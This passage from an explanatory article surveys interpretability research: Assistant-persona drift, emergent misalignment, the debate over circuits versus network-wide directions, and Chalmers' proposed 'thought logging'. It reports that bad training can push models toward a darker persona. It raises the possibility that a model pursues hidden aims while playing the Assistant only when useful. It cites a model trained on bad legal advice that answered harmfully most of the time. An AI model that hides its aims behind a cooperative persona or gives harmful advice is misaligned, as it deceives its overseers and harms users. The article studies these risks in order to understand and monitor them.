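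Personas can also change or break down. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant to one direction in a model's activations and finds that some ordinary conversations gradually move the model away from it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training examples both favour a darker character and damage the model's ability to represent characters. The more this happens, the less useful it is to predict the model's behaviour by asking what a certain character would do.

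Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network may be like a simulator that has no aims and only works out what the Assistant would probably do. At the other, it may have its own aims and play the Assistant only when this serves them, so predictions based on the persona could be reliable for a long time and then suddenly fail. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* says it is especially important to know whether models become less persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of training it to imitate text.

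### Circuits, directions and beliefs

Researchers disagree about which level of a language model to study. Some trace how small groups of components, called circuits, work together to produce an output. A full account at this level might reveal dangerous behaviour that never appears in tests. But even the network that computed XOR from two bits had about 45,000 circuit-based explanations, and the complete wiring diagram of the 6502 did not by itself show how the chip works.

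Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025) that years of work on small components had produced little of practical use. They recommended starting with patterns across the whole network that correspond to traits such as honesty, and going into more detail only where necessary. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in a similar direction with "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim and planned instead to pick concrete safety problems, measure progress on them, and try simple methods first.

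Research on emergent misalignment partly supports this approach. Wang and colleagues started with a change in behaviour and found features that controlled it, without tracing any circuits. But they also report that the sparse autoencoder, which came out of research on small components, helped them make progress faster than simpler methods for finding directions in a network. And they think explaining how the features interact may require circuit analysis. The disagreement is therefore more about which level researchers should study first than about which level is correct.

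In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes describing AI systems at a still higher level, by their propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. One goal is a "thought logging" system that would use facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its surroundings, to keep a running list of its attitudes. More advanced versions could also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. Chalmers notes that we have nothing like this for people, whose thoughts we infer mostly from their behaviour.

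Such a log would be far easier to read than a list of activations, but it would predict behaviour only if it included the attitudes that guide what the system does. Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on bad legal advice, and it gave a harmful answer to 92% of the questions within ten tries. If the model's choice of description reflects something like a belief, a log might correctly record that the model believes it is aligned. Someone who relied on that entry would not expect so many harmful answers.
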